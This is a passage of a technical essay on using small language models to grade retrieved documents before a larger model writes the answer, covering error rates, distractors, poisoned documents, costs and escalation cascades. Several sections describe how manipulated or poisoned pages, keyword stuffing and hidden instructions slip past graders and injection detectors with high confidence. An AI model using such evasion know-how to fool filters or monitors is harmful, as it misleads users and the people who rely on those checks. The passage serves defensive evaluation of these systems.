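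If 1 document in 1,000 is manipulated, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 achieved that rate on Liu's ordinary texts. But if it caught only 10% of the manipulated documents, roughly its result on BIPIA, about 9% of its alarms would be correct, the same as for the detector in the example.

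## What the grader's mistakes do to the written answer

If the grader throws out the hearing aid's manual, the writer has to answer from the remaining documents or from memory, unless the system searches again. If the grader passes the seller's page, the writer reads it and may detect that nothing supports the 40-hour claim. How much a weak grader harms the answer therefore depends on how many documents the answer needs and how well the writer handles bad ones.

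### From twenty documents to ten

Suppose 6 of the 20 search results are useful, and the grader passes 90% of useful documents and 30% of useless ones. On average, the writer receives

6 × 0.9 = 5.4 useful documents and 14 × 0.3 = 4.2 useless ones

The useful share rises from 30% to about 56% (5.4 / 9.6). If each of the six useful documents contains the whole answer and the grader's errors are independent, the grader would lose the answer by rejecting all six about once in a million questions.

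A question that compares two hearing aids may need both manuals. A grader with 90% recall has a 0.9², or 81%, chance of passing both, so the writer lacks at least one of them for nearly one in five such questions. The chance of passing every needed document falls to 73% for three documents and 66% for four.

Even 81% may be too high, because a document can be necessary without looking relevant. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of someone asking when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth without mentioning the film. A grader that reads only the second passage has little to connect it to the question.

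*Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used questions that need two to four passages and found that answer quality rose as the model writing the answer received more of the relevant ones. Quality fell when the researchers added distractors, which are passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer.

An operator can limit false rejections by choosing a recall first and accepting the resulting precision. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labeled examples to set a threshold that should keep a chosen share of relevant passages. The filter kept the intended share and cut the text sent to the writer to between a third and a half of its original length, with no loss of factual accuracy. With a recall of 99%, both manuals would get through 98% of the time. However, the guarantee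 applies only when new documents resemble the labeled ones, and a hostile author can write documents that don't.

### When the evidence is missing

False rejections would do much less harm if the model writing the answer declined to answer when it lacked the evidence. Chen and colleagues prompted 12 open models, with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents didn't contain the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Phi-4 had the lowest rate, but it also refused 18% of the questions it did have the evidence for. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, answered 49% of the questions with insufficient evidence and refused 12% of those with enough.

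The useless documents that remain can make this worse. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that models abstain less often when they have retrieved text to read. Chen and colleagues cite its finding that the rate of wrong answers rose from 10% with no documents to 66% with insufficient ones. In the worked example, the chance that at least one of the 14 useless documents passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁴, or 99.3%. A writer that is missing a manual will therefore almost never get a prompt with no documents, which might have indicated that something was missing.

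A writer can also abstain from questions it could answer from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was instructed to answer only from its documents. Given three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs, although it had answered about 84% of the questions correctly without documents. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team from memory, but it replied that it didn't have enough information when the retrieved passages lacked the answer. Chen and colleagues used passages related to the question, which may be why their models answered much more often. In a RAG system, the documents left after a false rejection will usually be related to the question too.

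The system can also check whether the documents that passed are sufficient as a group. Chen and colleagues built a scorer for this called RINSE, which combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small model that reads them all together treats them as sufficient. They paired sufficient sets of passages with insufficient ones and measured how often the scorer gave the sufficient set a higher score, so guessing would get 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837, compared with 0.784 for a large commercial model and 0.540 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was asked directly. A low score could trigger another search before the writer starts. But RINSE scored only 0.684 on its weakest dataset, and comparing pairs well doesn't establish a reliable cutoff for deciding whether a single set is sufficient.

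### One bad document beside a good one

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured what a false pass costs when the writer also has the right passage. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage and told it to abstain if the passage didn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − *p*(abstain | question, passage)

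They called a passage "hard" if this came to more than 0.8 and "weak" if it came to less than 0.2. They then placed one such passage next to a passage with the answer. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions with the right passage alone, and how many points each writer lost when a distractor stood beside it:

| Writer | Right passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
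|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

The largest writer lost six points to a hard distractor, about half as many as the smallest Llama did. It lost only one point to a weak distractor.

These figures give a rough idea of when a filter does more harm than good. Suppose a filter always removes the distractor but keeps the right passage only 90% of the time, and the writer always fails without that passage. With a hard distractor, the smaller writer, Llama-3.2-3B, would improve from 71.5% to 0.9 × 82.6% = 74.3%, while the larger one, Llama-3.3-70B, would fall from 75.2% to 0.9 × 81.1% = 73.0%.

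In practice, the larger model could answer some of the questions from memory. If it could do so for more than about 22% of the questions where the filter removed the right passage, the filter would help after all. With a weak distractor, it would have to do so for more than 71%. Removing a weak distractor is therefore rarely worth the risk of losing a useful document.

The useless documents that get past a grader are probably the more harmful ones. Amiraz and colleagues found that adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages near the top of the results more distracting on average, presumably because a passage that misleads one model tends to mislead another. The 4.2 useless documents in the worked example could therefore harm the answer more than 4.2 picked at random.

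Other studies disagree about the size of the problem. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models read five passages. When the researchers replaced two of the supporting passages with highly ranked ones that lacked the answer, accuracy on the questions the models answered fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%, possibly because the three remaining supporting passages were enough. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports that distractors cut the performance of state-of-the-art models by up to 80%, and that more reasoning made the results worse. That 80% is the largest drop in a benchmark that also covers tool use and irrelevant chat histories, so it isn't an estimate of how much a typical false pass would lower performance.

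False statements are harder for the writer to handle than irrelevant ones. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a study by Setiawan in which telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Apparent rigour can also sway a writer comparing sources. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models read four sources, one of which disagreed with the rest. Adding impossible statistics to that source's description of its methods increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. A seller who backed the 40-hour claim with an invented test might therefore persuade the writer as well as the grader.

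Training can make the writer more robust. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with highly distracting passages. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 32% on questions without a relevant passage and from 57% to 60% on questions with one. This reduces the harm from false passes without rejecting any documents, but the developer must be able to train the writer.

### Five poisoned documents

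Suppose an attacker plants five poisoned documents and the grader has a 10% chance of missing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all five share the same wording, the grader may treat them identically, in which case there is a 10% chance that all five get through and otherwise none do.

| | Independent errors | One shared fate |
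|---|---|---|
| Average number that pass | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one passes | 41% | 10% |
| At least three pass | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five pass | 0.001% | 10% |

The average is the same in both cases, so a grader's miss rate alone doesn't show which case is more likely. Independent errors are worse if a single false page is enough to mislead the writer, but shared errors are much worse if the writer follows the majority of its documents. Real attacks probably fall between the two cases, since an attacker can reword the five pages and still repeat the same claim in each.

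*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filtering out such documents makes answers safer, and found little benefit. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered questions in four areas, including health and finance, from collections with misleading text added to 10, 30 or 50% of the documents. With 30% altered, another model rated 14.7% of the answers dangerous without a filter and 10.3% with an "oracle" filter that removed exactly the altered documents. With 10% altered, the rates were 9.3% without a filter and 14.3% with the oracle. Removing every altered document is unlikely to have made the answers more dangerous, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise.

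This is weak evidence against filters. The researchers tested them on only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and its answers were rarely dangerous to begin with, which left little for a filter to improve. In longer conversations, where documents from earlier questions stayed in the prompt, the rates were much higher and removing poisoned documents did help:

| Writer | Dangerous advice, usual documents | Dangerous advice, poisoned documents removed |
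|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39% | 28% |

The removal again relied on knowing which documents were poisoned, so a real filter would do worse. The absolute rates are also far too high. The model that rated the answers agreed poorly with human annotators (kappa of 0.12) and flagged nearly three times as many answers as they did, often because it classified a discussion of a risk as dangerous advice.

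Yu and colleagues also found that, in the answers that people labeled, writers didn't give safer advice after acknowledging a contradiction. For each of the four models, the rate of dangerous advice differed by no more than about two percentage points between answers that acknowledged a contradiction and answers that didn't. So when an answer mentions conflicting sources, a developer can't assume that the writer has dealt with a false pass.

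A larger writer didn't reliably solve the problem. Among the Qwen models, the rate of dangerous advice rose from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 94% at 32 billion. Some of that rise may come from the rating, because the researchers used a different rater for the largest model, and it exaggerated danger even more. GPT-4o gave dangerous advice at most 0.5% of the time with the ordinary prompt. But when the researchers told the models to reconcile the contradictions before answering, the rate rose to 7% for GPT-4o and 39% for GPT-4o-mini.

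### Complete systems with and without a grader

Corrective RAG, an early system of this kind, uses the grader to decide whether to search again. In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained T5-large (0.77 billion parameters) to score each document from −1 to 1. If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the retrieved documents and trims them to their relevant parts. If all score below a lower threshold, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the trimmed documents with web results, so a grading mistake does less damage.

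The grader judged retrieval results correctly 84% of the time on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things. ChatGPT managed 65% at best, but the small grader had trained on data from PopQA. These are the scores of the complete systems on PopQA, short biographies, true-or-false health claims and multiple-choice science questions:

| Writer | PopQA | Biographies | Health | Science |
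|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary RAG | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Corrective RAG | 54.9 | 47.7 | 59.5 | 53.7 |
| Llama-2-7B trained to use retrieved text, ordinary RAG | 52.8 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 53.2 |
| The same trained model, Corrective RAG | 59.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 68.6 |

Much of the gain on PopQA came from trimming. Without it, the untrained writer's score fell to 49.8%, below ordinary RAG. The grader scored each piece of text for trimming, and it helped more by cutting irrelevant sentences than by accepting or rejecting whole sets of documents. Yan and colleagues say the middle verdict makes the system much less dependent on the grader's accuracy, but removing it lowered PopQA scores by less than one point for either writer.

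In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) used the same grader with Phi-3-mini, a newer writer with 3.8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 54.4% on PopQA but only from 84.8% to 85.2% on the science questions, where Llama-2-7B had gained ten points. Phi-3-mini could already answer most of the science questions without retrieved documents, so better documents could help only a little. The grader's scores were also inconclusive for 88% of these questions. The 0.4-point gain comes from a single run and amounts to about five questions.

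The reproduction also shows how much a rejection can harm the answer. When the grader rejected every document, Phi-3-mini still correctly answered 73% of questions about countries and 55% of those about sports, but none of those about authors, composers or directors. Some of these rejections must have been correct, so the zeros don't measure the effect of false rejections alone. But the grader does make such errors. It gave a low score to a correct document about who directed *Titanic*, possibly because it had learned to match the kinds of names in its training data. It also passed documents that didn't help, perhaps by mistake. For questions about people's religion, it most often judged at least one document good enough, but the writer answered only 5% of these 40 questions correctly.

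In *Tiny-Critic RAG*, a false rejection should do less harm. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to return a one-token verdict on the retrieved documents as a set. If it rejects them, the system runs another search and, according to the paper's formula, adds the new documents to the old ones. A false rejection therefore leads to an extra search but doesn't remove any evidence. But correctly rejected documents also stay in the prompt.

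The test used 5,000 questions and a 45% rate of noise, which consisted of similar-looking passages without the answer and passages with falsified names, dates or places:

| | F1 for spotting bad documents | Faithfulness of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No grader | – | 0.44 |
| Trained Qwen3-1.7B | 0.912 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.934 | 0.88 |

The trained small grader nearly matched GPT-4o-mini, and both brought faithfulness close to the 0.89 that the system without a grader reached on clean documents. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's statements that its documents support, so an answer that repeats a falsified date from its documents counts as faithful even though it is wrong. Wu and colleagues don't report how many answers were correct. They also didn't test a system that runs the extra search for every question, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the grader rather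 than the additional documents.

None of these systems has a large writer, though that is the usual reason for using a cheap grader. Yan and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter writers, Yalavarthi used a smaller one, and the only writer that Wu and colleagues name is Llama-3-8B. The most useful missing experiment would give a current flagship model the same search results unfiltered, filtered by a small grader and filtered by a large one, then count its correct answers. Without it, there is no direct measurement of whether a small grader helps or hurts such a writer.

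### Mistakes that the grader and writer share

The writer is a useful second check only if it can spot documents that misled the grader. Suppose the grader passes 10% of misleading documents, and the writer would believe 20% of them if it read them all. If their mistakes are independent, 2% of misleading documents get past both. In general, if *p* and *q* are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, the share is

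*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models used as judges, and 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same Qwen-2.5-7B model. If the grader's and writer's errors were correlated to the same degree, the share would be about 5% for different models and 6% to 7% for models trained from the same base model. These correlations come from judging answers, so they only illustrate the possible size of the effect.

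The best evidence on documents comes from Amiraz and colleagues, who compared seven models from three families and found that the same passages tended to distract all of them. The correlations were high, but they measure how similarly the models ranked the passages, so a larger model may still resist a passage that misleads a smaller one. One passage said that many people wrongly believe a song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its distracting effect was 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the larger model, as the writer, could have corrected the smaller one's grading mistake even though both belong to the same family.

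Other work suggests that the risk is higher when the grader and the larger model come from the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions if they had the same developer or architecture. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models checking solutions to problems tended to accept wrong ones from their own family, and that dissimilar checkers helped more. However, those models were checking another model's output, while a document grader reads text that neither it nor the larger model wrote.

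Choosing a grader from another model family is sensible but may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that different families didn't consistently make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as their abilities rose. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one cheap model built for making decisions, so even a different kind of model may make the same mistakes.

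No study here measures the most important quantity, how often a writer answers wrongly because of a misleading document that its grader passed. A developer could measure this by collecting the misleading documents the grader passes, giving each to the writer alongside a good document, and counting the wrong answers. Repeating the test with graders from the writer's model family and from other families would show whether changing families helps.

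### What a "passed" label does to the writer

Some systems tell the writer that its documents have passed a check. This could make the writer trust a wrongly passed document more than an unlabeled one. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), models answered trivia questions and then saw a note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source. The note led seven of the eight models to reverse between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. The effect grew with the apparent authority of the source, and the note had a larger effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

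A label also seems to do little to make a model take a source's reliability into account. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models' trust in a claim depended on the reliability of its source. For GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, the measure was close to zero, even when the prompt described the claim as verified or as a web search result.

Both experiments differ somewhat from a grader's label. In the trivia test, the note itself supplied the wrong answer, while a "passed" label comes with a whole document that the writer can examine. The effect of such a label on a writer's caution remains unmeasured. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swaps the "high" and "low" reliability labels on a set of sources, leaves the evidence unchanged and checks whether the model's verdict changes. A developer could run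 the same kind of test with and without "passed" labels. Until then, leaving grades out of the writer's prompt is safer, particularly when the grader has checked only relevance and the writer might read "passed" as "true".

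## What a cheap grader saves and when to call a larger model

A grader costs money on every document but saves money only on the ones it rejects, because the larger model doesn't have to read those. Whether it lowers the bill depends mostly on the gap between the two models' prices.

### When rejecting documents pays for the grading

Suppose a search returns *n* documents of *t* tokens each, and the small and large models cost *p*ₛ and *p*ₗ per input token. Without a grader, the writer reads everything for *ntp*ₗ. If the grader rejects a share *d* of the tokens, grading and reading together cost

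*ntp*ₛ + (1 − *d*)*ntp*ₗ

which is less than *ntp*ₗ only if

*d* > *p*ₛ / *p*ₗ

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $4. Grading with Haiku saves money if it rejects more than 2.5% of the tokens when Opus writes the answer, or more than 5% when Sonnet does. With 20 documents of equal length, rejecting two is enough in either case.

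This ratio can change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest model at the time, by about 80% and left the price of the largest, Sol, unchanged, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Luna's input price fell from $1 to $0.20 while Sol's stayed at $5 (*Sol now costs over 20% less*, OpenAI developer forum), so the break-even share dropped from 20% to 4%. A promotion on Sol in August raised the share to 5%.

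The formula leaves out the grading instructions and the verdict. If the instructions and question take *g* tokens, and the verdict takes *o* tokens at an output price of *b*ₛ, grading one document costs

*c*ₛ = (*t* + *g*)*p*ₛ + *ob*ₛ

and the filter saves money only if *d* > *c*ₛ / (*tp*ₗ).

The table below applies this to 20 average web pages, which Anthropic puts at about 2,500 tokens each. It assumes 300 tokens of instructions per page, four pages that pass and a 500-token answer from Opus:

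| | No filter | Haiku filters, 10-token verdicts | Haiku filters, 500-token verdicts | Opus filters, 10-token verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | – | $0.006 | $0.011 | $0.228 |
| Reading | $0.200 | $0.040 | $0.040 | $0.040 |
| Writing | $0.010 | $0.010 | $0.010 | $0.010 |
| **Total** | **$0.210** | **$0.056** | **$0.061** | **$0.278** |

Filtering with Haiku cuts the bill by more than 70%, while filtering with Opus costs more than not filtering at all. The column with 500-token verdicts is the more realistic one for Haiku because users can't switch off its reasoning. With OpenAI's models too, extra reasoning costs more only because it produces more tokens, since OpenAI generally charges the same rates at every reasoning level.

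Reasoning matters much more when the documents are short. Opus can read a 200-token passage for $0.0008. Grading that passage with Haiku costs $0.0003 if the verdict takes 500 tokens, so the filter has to reject more than 37.5% of the passages to save money. If the verdict takes 2,000 tokens, grading costs $0.00105, and the filter loses money even if it rejects everything.

A filter can also raise the bill when users ask many questions about the same documents. Anthropic lets developers store a prompt for five minutes or an hour, which cuts the price of rereading those tokens with Opus from $4 per million to $0.20. Rereading 20 stored pages then costs $0.010. A filter that picks different pages for each question usually makes the stored prompt useless, so the pages that pass are charged at full price. A single page then costs as much as rereading all 20 stored pages, and grading adds to that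 cost.

Long prompts and repeated searches can also add to the cost. Haiku's prices rise fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so grading 50 average pages together would cost about $0.063 in input tokens, versus about $0.013 separately. If a system searches the web again after rejecting every page, Anthropic charges $0.01 per search, about as much as grading all 20 pages with 500-token verdicts.

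The grader also adds a delay, because the writer can't start until grading is finished. Arampatzis, Perifanis and Arampatzis report in *Justification Retrieval with LLMs, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Labels* that Qwen2.5-3B graded about 8 passages per second and the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2 about 20. At those speeds, grading 20 passages takes Qwen roughly 2.4 seconds and StableLM roughly 1 second. A commercial model can grade all 20 in parallel, and the delay is then the time the slowest verdict takes.

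### Escalating uncertain documents

With escalation, the small model grades every document and refers a share *e* of them to a larger model. The average cost per document is

*c*ₛ + *ec*ₗ

where *c*ₗ is the cost of a grade from the larger model. This beats using the larger model for every document only if

*e* < 1 − *c*ₛ / *c*ₗ

In the example, a Haiku grade with 500 tokens of output costs $0.00053, and a 10-token Opus verdict costs $0.0114. Grading every page with Haiku first is therefore cheaper than grading everything with Opus, as long as fewer than 95% of the pages go on to Opus.

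That test is easy to pass because grading everything with Opus is the most expensive option in the table. Compared with using no filter, escalation saves money only if Haiku refers fewer than about 66% of the pages, assuming four pages still pass the filter. The cost of grading depends mostly on the referral rate. Referring 10% of the pages adds $0.023 per question, about twice the cost of having Haiku grade all 20.

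If Opus is also the writer, having it grade an uncertain page first costs more than it can save. Grading the page costs $0.0114, while reading it as part of the writing prompt costs $0.010. Grading with Opus can still improve the answer by keeping a distracting or false page out of the prompt. Sonnet, a mid-priced model, grades a page for about $0.0057, so using it also saves money if it rejects more than 57% of the pages it receives.

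Escalating even a small share of documents can affect most questions. If Haiku has an independent 10% chance of referring each page to the larger model, the chance that it refers at least one of a question's 20 pages is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Most users would then wait for a second round of grading before the writer could start.

### Setting the threshold on labelled data

The usual rule is to accept the small model's verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold *λ* and otherwise send the document to a larger model. Small graders are often nearly as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, so setting *λ* at 0.9 doesn't guarantee that 90% of the accepted verdicts will be right. The developer therefore has to choose the threshold by testing it on examples that people have labelled.

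Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to do this for judges that choose the better of two answers. The developer picks a tolerable rate of disagreement with humans, *α*, and a tolerable chance that the method fails, *δ*. The method then chooses *λ* so that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

P(verdict matches the human | confidence ≥ *λ*) ≥ 1 − *α*

The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the wrong verdicts above the threshold and calculates the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with that count. It stops before this upper limit exceeds *α*. For example, with *α* and *δ* both at 10% and 200 verdicts above the threshold, at most 14 can be wrong. An observed error rate of 10% would be too high, because the true rate could easily be higher.

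This safety margin makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement on ChatArena, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. Their cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the target in 91% of runs. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold chosen from the observed error rate without a margin, met it in only 54%.

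For a cascade, the method sets a separate threshold for each judge, using only the examples that the earlier judges declined. It also divides *δ* among the judges so that the guarantee covers the whole system.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the system then has to refer or abandon more cases. Mistral-7B agreed with humans on 62% of pairs from AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 points on average. When a correct verdict was compared with a wrong one, the correct verdict had the higher confidence slightly less than half the time. Jung and colleagues improved the confidence scores by prompting the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the results. The average gap fell to 7.5 points, and the correct verdict now had the higher confidence 63% of the time,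 which is still not much better than chance.

The extra prompts also add to the cost. These are some of the results on ChatArena, where a cost of 1 is what a single GPT-4 verdict on every pair would cost:

| Judges | Target agreement | Pairs that got a verdict | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone (78% agreement) | – | 100% | 1.00 |
| Cascade, one prompt per judge | 85% | 61% | 0.66 |
| Cascade, five prompts per judge | 85% | 63% | 2.85 |
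| Cascade, one prompt per judge | 80% | 78% | 0.22 |
| Cascade without GPT-4 | 80% | 68% | 0.13 |

Jung and colleagues describe the five-prompt version as about 40% cheaper than GPT-4, which is true if GPT-4 also gets five prompts. But it costs nearly three times as much as asking GPT-4 for one verdict per pair, and it answers only two more pairs in every hundred than the one-prompt version. The costs also include only calls to OpenAI's models, so they leave out the cost of running Mistral.

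Between 22% and 39% of the pairs got no verdict from any judge in these cascades. Someone comparing chatbots can leave those pairs out, although Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, warn that this can bias the comparison if the judge abstains more often on some models than on others. A document filter has to pass or reject each undecided document, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

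Overall agreement is also the wrong target for a filter, because a grader can score well on it by rejecting nearly everything. A developer would do better to set separate error limits for confident passes and confident rejections, or to set a minimum recall. This takes more labels, because useful documents are scarce. With *α* and *δ* at 10%, the developer needs 22 labelled examples to show that the error rate is below the limit, even if the grader makes no mistakes. If the limit applies to useful documents and they make up 10% of the collection, the developer has to label about 220 documents to find that many.

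The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases the system will grade. Twenty search results for one question are not independent, so 500 labelled documents from 25 questions provide much less information than one document from each of 500 questions. Jung and colleagues tested one change of source by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and testing them on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but none of the answers was written to mislead the judge, so the result is weak evidence about hostile documents.

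A system can also have carefully adjusted thresholds without any such guarantee. Arampatzis and colleagues entered several small graders in the relevance-judgment task of TREC's 2025 RAG track, with 105 questions and 20 passages for each. Their "hybrid" graders combined the model's grade, the passage's keyword-search score and its word overlap with the question, measured as

overlap = (words in both texts) / (different words in the two texts together)

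They then set cut-offs for each grade from 0 to 4 to keep the grades from bunching together. They conclude that this calibration makes labelling more consistent, but the best of the five entries had a kappa of only 0.05 with the official grades, and two were slightly below zero. Arampatzis and colleagues say agreement was low because it is hard to judge whether a passage justifies an answer. That may be part of the reason, but a kappa this low would make any of these graders nearly useless as a filter. Adding word overlap to the score could also make keyword stuffing more effective, because repeating the question raises two of the three components.

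### Confident mistakes stay with the small model

Escalation by confidence works only when the grader is unsure about its mistakes. Suppose the grader passes a share *a* of misleading documents, is unsure about a share *u* of those, and the larger model rejects a share *r* of what it receives. The share of misleading documents that still reach the writer is

*a*(1 − *ur*)

The larger model can correct only the mistakes it is sent. If the grader passes 30% of the documents it should reject, and refers only the one in ten of those it is unsure about, 27% of the bad documents still get through even when the larger model never makes a mistake.

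Hostile documents are likely to have a low *u*, because text that raises a document's grade may also raise the grader's confidence in that grade. In the comparison by Lan and colleagues, the larger Prompt Guard classifier gave the attacks it missed an average probability of only 1% of being attacks. A threshold near 50% would have sent few of them to a larger model. An attacker could also write pages that leave the grader unsure, which would raise the operator's bill.

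The seller's page about the hearing aid shows the problem. It names the model, answers the question exactly and gives a plausible number, so a relevance grader is likely to grade it with high confidence. A badly scanned copy of the manual might get a low-confidence grade and go to the larger model, although it needs the check least.

### Other reasons to refer a document

The simplest way to refer documents without relying on the grader's confidence is to pick them at random, as an audit. Referring 5% of the documents that pass stops only about 5% of the false passes, but it can reveal a problem. If 60 manipulated pages pass in a month, the chance that the audit picks at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. If 300 audited documents include no false passes, the true rate of false passes is probably below 1%. With four passes per question, auditing 5% of them with Opus would add only about $0.002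 per question. People should check some of the audited documents too, since the same page can mislead a larger model.

Referral by source covers the pages most likely to be deceptive. For example, a system could refer every seller's page that passes but trust the manufacturer's manual. As with fixed source weights, the text on the page can't change the rule. But a trusted site can contain reviews anybody can write, so the rule should depend on who wrote the text as well as the web address.

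Referral by consequence means checking more carefully when a mistake would do more harm, such as in a question about a drug dose. A system can also wait for the writer's draft and refer only the documents that the draft's main claim depends on. For the hearing aid, this might mean checking one page instead of 20. But the user waits longer, and the check comes too late if an instruction hidden in another page has already changed the draft. The case for referral by source or consequence rests mostly on reasoning, so an operator would need to measure how many false passes either rule catches.

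There is more evidence for adding a second grader from another model family, though the results are mixed. Voting among similar small judges barely improved accuracy in SLMJURY, but a panel of three families nearly halved the success of automated attacks in Maloyan's tests. However, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that earlier research found judges from different families making errors in the same direction. Its own experiments used models from only one family, and it describes repeating its main test across families as the most valuable next step.

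A second cheap grader costs little, but resolving its disagreements with the first can be expensive. In the earlier example, the grader passed 90% of 6 useful documents and 30% of 14 useless ones. If a second grader has the same error rates and its errors are independent, the two disagree on

6 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 14 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 7 documents

Referring all seven to Opus costs about $0.08, more than the whole filtered answer in the table, but reduces the average number of useless documents that pass unchecked from 4.2 to about 1.3. Rejecting the seven would cost nothing but would lower recall from 90% to 81%. If the graders make similar mistakes, they will disagree less often, which lowers the cost of referrals but leaves more of their errors undetected.

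### Correcting the grader's error rates

An audit checked by people also lets an operator correct statistics based on the grader's verdicts. Suppose *θ* is the true share of useful documents, *q*₁ is the grader's recall, and *q*₀ is the share of useless documents that it rejects. The share it passes overall is

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

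For the grader in the last example, *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.7. If it passes 48% of documents, the corrected share is (0.48 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 30%. An operator who relied on the uncorrected pass rate would think the search step was much better than it is.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this 1978 formula to language models that judge other models' answers. It estimates *q*₁ and *q*₀ from a sample that people have labelled and calculates a margin of error that accounts for the size of that sample. In a test that used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six chatbots' win rates, the correction reduced the bias for all six, but the 95% intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide.

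Human labels alone can give a better estimate than a corrected judge. The analysis by Lee and colleagues implies that when *q*₀ and *q*₁ are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected judge to have the smaller error with the same number of labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

Other methods combine the two kinds of information more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over many items and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled ones. An improved version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. For the example grader, with 200 randomly chosen documents labelled by people and an unlimited number graded by the model, the approximate 95% margins are:

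| Method | Estimated share of useful documents |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 30% ± 6.4 points |
| Grader's pass rate, corrected with the formula | 30% ± 9.6 points |
| Best weighted combination of both | 30% ± 5.3 points |

The formula does worst here because dividing by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 magnifies the uncertainty, much more so for weak judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds that when a judge is right only 60% of the time, the formula's intervals are about ten times as wide as those of the more efficient methods.

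However, Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays accurate when the share of good items differs from the share in the sample people labelled, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. The formula requires only that *q*₀ and *q*₁ stay the same. That is plausible when a search engine returns more useless pages of the usual kind, but the assumption fails when authors write pages to mislead the grader, because this lowers *q*₀.

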